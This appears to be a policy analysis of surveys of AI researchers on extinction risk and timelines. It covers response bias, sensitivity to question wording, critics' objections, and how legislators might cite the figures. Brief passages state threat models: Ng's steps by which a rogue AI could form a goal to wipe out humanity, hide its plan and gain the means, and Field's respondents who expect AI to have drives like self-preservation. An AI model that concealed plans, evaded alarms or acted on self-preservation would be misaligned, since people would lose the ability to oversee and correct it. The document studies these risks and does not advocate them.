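A nuclear engineer might object that putting a failure rate and a guess in one table makes them look like the same kind of number. The objection is worth taking seriously because Karger and colleagues found that one group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they read examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". A similar reduction would turn the researchers' 5% into about 1 in 20 million over a century, which would satisfy even the strictest nuclear requirement. AI Impacts doubts that the effect explains its own results, partly because researchers with a tiny chance in mind would more naturally have entered 0% or 1% than 5%.

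The contrast with nuclear power is only partial, because the strictest nuclear requirement also depends on a calculation. Nobody has watched a plant for 10 million years. But the engineers have good evidence for the numbers that go into their calculation, which AI researchers lack.

Ng did the calculation without that evidence. He split extinction by a rogue AI into three steps and guessed a probability for each: a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (0.1%), other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (1%), and the rogue system gains the means to do it (1%). Multiplying them gives 1 in 10 million, but this is only valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system capable of forming such a plan might also be good at hiding it, in which case 1% is too low for the second step. If all three guesses were 10%, the answer would be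 0.1%, which is 10,000 times higher and ten times the second nuclear limit. Ng called his figures hypothetical and the assumptions debatable, and he covered only one route to extinction. But unlike a survey median, his method lets readers see which guess is responsible for the answer.

AI Impacts answers the general objection by arguing that governments cannot avoid guessing. A decision to rush a technology, or to regulate it carefully, depends on an assumption about the size of its benefits and harms. Officials who refuse to use a probability because nobody can measure it still act as though the risk were above or below some level, without telling anyone what that level is. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

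This is a good argument for having an estimate, but not for treating 5% as a measurement, and AI Impacts does not use it that way. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey, recommends urgent and more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers. Ng, one of the survey's sharpest critics, also wanted the government to do more analysis, though he expected very different answers. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to work out the steps to each catastrophe and estimate their probabilities.

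Bengio's proposal to the Senate forum would avoid part of the problem. He wanted developers of very powerful systems to show that each one is sufficiently safe before they receive authorisation, as drug companies must for a new medicine. A regulator would then not need to know the chance that AI in general will end in disaster. It would still need to set a limit for "sufficiently safe", like the nuclear limits, and have a way to tell whether a system meets it.

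## Are these surveys good enough evidence for making law?

The surveys can show a legislature that many AI researchers take the risk of a catastrophe seriously and disagree widely about its size. They aren't reliable enough to set numbers in a law, such as the year by which a regulator must be ready or the level of risk at which it must refuse a licence. The low response rate is the easiest flaw to criticize, but the wording of the questions is a bigger problem for the predicted dates. The answers from 2023 are also now old.

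### The 85% who did not answer

In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts could reach took the survey. AI Impacts defends this rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The 15% rate is therefore ordinary, but the sample could still be biased.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the organisers looked for bias by comparing public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. They found that some groups were less likely to take part than others.

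| Group | Participation | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction-level outcomes as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | Little difference |
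| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | HLMI 11 years earlier, and a median of 10% for extinction-level outcomes (both for people who took their first degree in Asia) |

The last row shows the clearest difference of opinion. More answers from Asia would have made the forecasts earlier and the estimated risk higher, which is the opposite of what the critics suspect.

A citation count doesn't show whether someone ignored the invitation because they find talk of extinction silly. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. The result doesn't seem to come from people who were already worried and keen on the topic either. Among respondents who had thought "a little"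 or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome was still 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot.

One table in the journal paper makes that last difference look far larger, but officials should not quote it because its figures are implausible. In the table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Those percentages would mean that about 1,000 people in these two groups gave more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more, so almost none of the other 970 or so respondents could have done so.

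AI Impacts also calculated how far people who dropped out partway could have moved the medians. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Suppose the missing 5% were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. Adding them back at the bottom of the ranking would move the median to the current 47.5th percentile on the general question and the current 45th on the extinction questions, where the answer is still 5%.

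This settles the matter of drop-outs, but most of the people who were missing never started. A similar calculation for them is less comfortable. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the median for everyone AI Impacts reached falls below 5% once

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × *x* < 50%

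which happens when *x* is below 48.6%. A gap of nine percentage points between those who answered and those who didn't would be enough. That is not far-fetched, since the share was only 48% among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

A legislator can safely say that a substantial share of researchers see a real risk. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of the whole group would still give that answer. The legislator should be less confident that the middle researcher would say 5%.

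Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face described a different problem to Scientific American. The survey left out the leading AI ethics conferences, so it excluded some of the people who study AI's harms professionally. Adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the results, but none of them specialises in ethics.

### Two formats, seventeen years apart

AI Impacts asked every timing question in two formats. It asked half the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years away, and the second put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

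Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. The 50% date for FAOL was about 70 years later than the date for HLMI. The 2023 forecasts also put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than human workers could by definition do both jobs. A law based on one of these dates would therefore depend on how the survey question was worded.

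The organisers use several question formats on purpose and report the differences. Their comparison over time still holds despite those differences, since even the 2023 format that produced the later forecast gave 34 years, which is sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. They also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years.

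Analysts also have to use judgement when they fit the curves and combine them, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A forum post on expert surveys, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, which gives a very different impression from "50% by 2047".

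The risk figures are less sensitive to wording than the dates are. The medians on the four risk questions were all 5% or 10%, and a majority of respondents gave at least 5% on each. Yet the White House and the British government quoted only the dates. The risk figures were consistent only across the wordings that AI Impacts tried, however. A different wording in Karger and colleagues' experiment produced far lower answers.

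### How good are AI researchers at forecasting?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes in its preprint that its respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The journal version adds that specialists in other subjects have forecast poorly, and that the answers differ so much that most of them can't be close to the truth. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, which is the main argument for surveying thousands of people instead of asking a few famous ones.

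The 2016 forecasts have a mixed record. Zhang and colleagues found that two of that survey's milestones had happened by January 2022, about half as many as the forecasts implied. Chance could explain the difference, and both milestones came earlier than forecast. Later respondents seem to have thought the 2016 dates were too early. They gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and earlier dates for the other three. Over the same period, however, the forecast date for HLMI, which includes all of those tasks, moved earlier.

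Forecasts for similar milestones can also differ by several years, as they do in mathematics. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. About 250 people gave estimates for each task in the survey. In the combined forecast, the chance of AI solving such a problem reached 50% in 27 years, or about 2050. The chance of AI routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals reached 50% in 22 years.

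Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI system independently solving a Millennium Prize problem, about 15 years earlier than the researchers' date. There were only 17 forecasters, and they could follow progress after October 2023. Their question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but this should have made their date later, so it can't explain the gap.

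The researchers' record is too mixed for a legislator to correct their predicted dates by adding or subtracting a few years. A law that takes effect when an AI system passes a specified test would be safer than one that takes effect in a specified year.

### Van Erven's complaint and Grace's answer

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. He also said it was unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist, and he believes such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not necessarily "to the exclusion of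 all else".

Her reply defends asking the question, but the answers are still vague. A question about total risk has to be somewhat vague, because naming one mechanism leaves out the others. Naming one can also raise the estimates, as the higher median on the control question suggests. But for lawmaking, van Erven has a point. Licensing AI developers, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping AI out of nuclear command address different dangers, and legislators can't use a 5% chance of extinction by unspecified means to choose among them.

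Grace makes a narrower and stronger case in the *FAQ*: the surveys can refute the common view that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that view were true, the public would have good reason to relax. Rough guesses can be enough to refute it, because they can show that researchers are worried even if their probabilities are wrong.

Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the short time they spent on the survey supports his view. The organisers estimated a median of 16 minutes for the whole survey, which covered dates, jobs, risks and research priorities. Someone drafting a safety standard for a chemical plant would not accept a probability produced that quickly.

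Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The *FAQ* replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please any funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so readers don't have to take this on trust.

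### Which survey did the committee read?

Three other recent studies could give a committee quite different impressions of expert opinion: *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the University College London survey; *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025); and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

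| Study | Answers | What people gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk |
| Field | 111 | Agreement or disagreement with nine statements | 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| MIT | 272 | Probability of catastrophic harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the risks |

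O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were only 4.3% of those invited. Anyone who rejects the Expert Survey because of its response rate would therefore have to reject this one too.

The team sorted the written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk looks small partly because related worries have their own categories: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together the four come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The team's own grouping of worries about how people use AI covers nearly 25%, so the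 order of priorities stands, but the gap is smaller than when existential risk is counted alone, at 3%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes for Responsible AI UK that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

The result can also be consistent with the Expert Survey, because a person's greatest worry isn't a measure of how likely they think each outcome is. If 100 researchers each saw a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will fill the next election with fake videos, all 100 might name the videos as their greatest worry. One survey would then correctly report a median estimate of 10% for extinction, and the other would correctly report that extinction was nobody's main worry. People also take precautions against risks that aren't their greatest worry, as most homeowners do when they insure against fire.

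The two surveys give similar results on similar questions. When the Expert Survey's eleven scenarios are ranked by how many people thought each deserved "extreme" concern, false information comes first and a catastrophe from an AI with badly set goals comes seventh. Top worries help a legislature decide what to deal with first. They can't show whether a less pressing danger needs a law, and it would be false to report the London result as "only 3% of researchers think AI is an existential risk."

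To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% answered. He also invited some personal contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. Respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a controllable tool, expects people to be able to switch it off, and thinks others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other expects advanced AI to behave like an agent with drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents also knew the least about concepts from AI safety research. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

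His sample is too small and too mixed to measure opinion in the field, but it shows how much the impression a survey gives can depend on which statement is quoted. Besides the 77% who thought researchers should be concerned, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Campaigners on either side could accurately quote the figure that suits them, but at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since the percentages add up to 120%.

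The paper also contains errors like those made in Parliament. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals. But the results table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. Field also writes that 10% of AI Impacts' respondents "answered 2026" for human-level AI, which misreports a 10% probability as a share of respondents.

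The MIT figures sound the most alarming, mainly because the survey defines catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would the collapse of democratic norms or more than $100 billion in damage, which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005. If 18 such risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so this overstates what the panel believed, but it shows that the result is far from a forecast of extinction. The published probabilities are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them. The panel consisted largely of people who work on AI risk, governance or policy, whereas AI Impacts invited everyone who had published at certain venues.

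For lawmaking, the panel has one advantage over the Expert Survey, because its members also estimated the risks if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They expected these precautions to help, but still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. A legislator could at least see where the experts expected modest measures to fall short.

### Old answers in new papers

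A figure quoted in late 2026 may come from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. An official who checks only the publication year will think the data is more recent than it is. The journal article on the 2023 survey appeared two years after people answered, and the London paper is dated March 2026 but reports answers from the summer of 2024.

The surveys' forecast dates become outdated faster than their risk figures. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it could easily have moved again in the three years since. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome may also have changed, but it stayed the same through three surveys, so there is less reason to expect a large jump.

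Newer evidence, including AI Impacts' 2024 round and the survey that Sandle reported, does not simply replace the 2023 figures. The most recent forecasts come from a smaller panel that answers new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers April and May 2026. It includes 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier. Both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, though most individuals changed theirs little.

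The panel's dates are no earlier than the old ones. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the 50% date to roughly 2057. That is later than the 50% date of 2047 for HLMI, even though the panel's definition covers only non-physical work and so should be easier to meet. The difference may come partly from requiring a majority of panellists to agree. Still, officials can't assume that updating an old survey date would produce an earlier one.

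The reporting of newer results has also been disputed. One reader of *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, argued that the post's summary misreported the answers behind a headline 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

### Wording that an official could use

The safest figure to cite is the median on the AI advances question. More people answered that question than the other direct questions about extinction, and it doesn't ask them to assume that HLMI will exist. An official should also give the share who answered at least 10%, because a median alone doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, and should mention the control question's higher median so that it doesn't come as a surprise if someone else raises it.

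Each number is also worth checking in both the journal and the project's web page. The web page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the exact questions, but at least one of its figures differs from the journal's. It lists 5% of respondents as answering "very unlikely" when asked whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, while the journal lists 26%. The web page's figures for that question add up to only 80%, so the journal is probably right.

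A briefing or an explanatory note to a bill could put it like this:

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and 47% of the researchers said 10% or more. A similar question about losing control of AI had a median answer of 10%. These answers are rough judgements and should not be treated as a measurement of the risk. The survey was taken by 15% of those contacted, and it predates most of today's AI systems.
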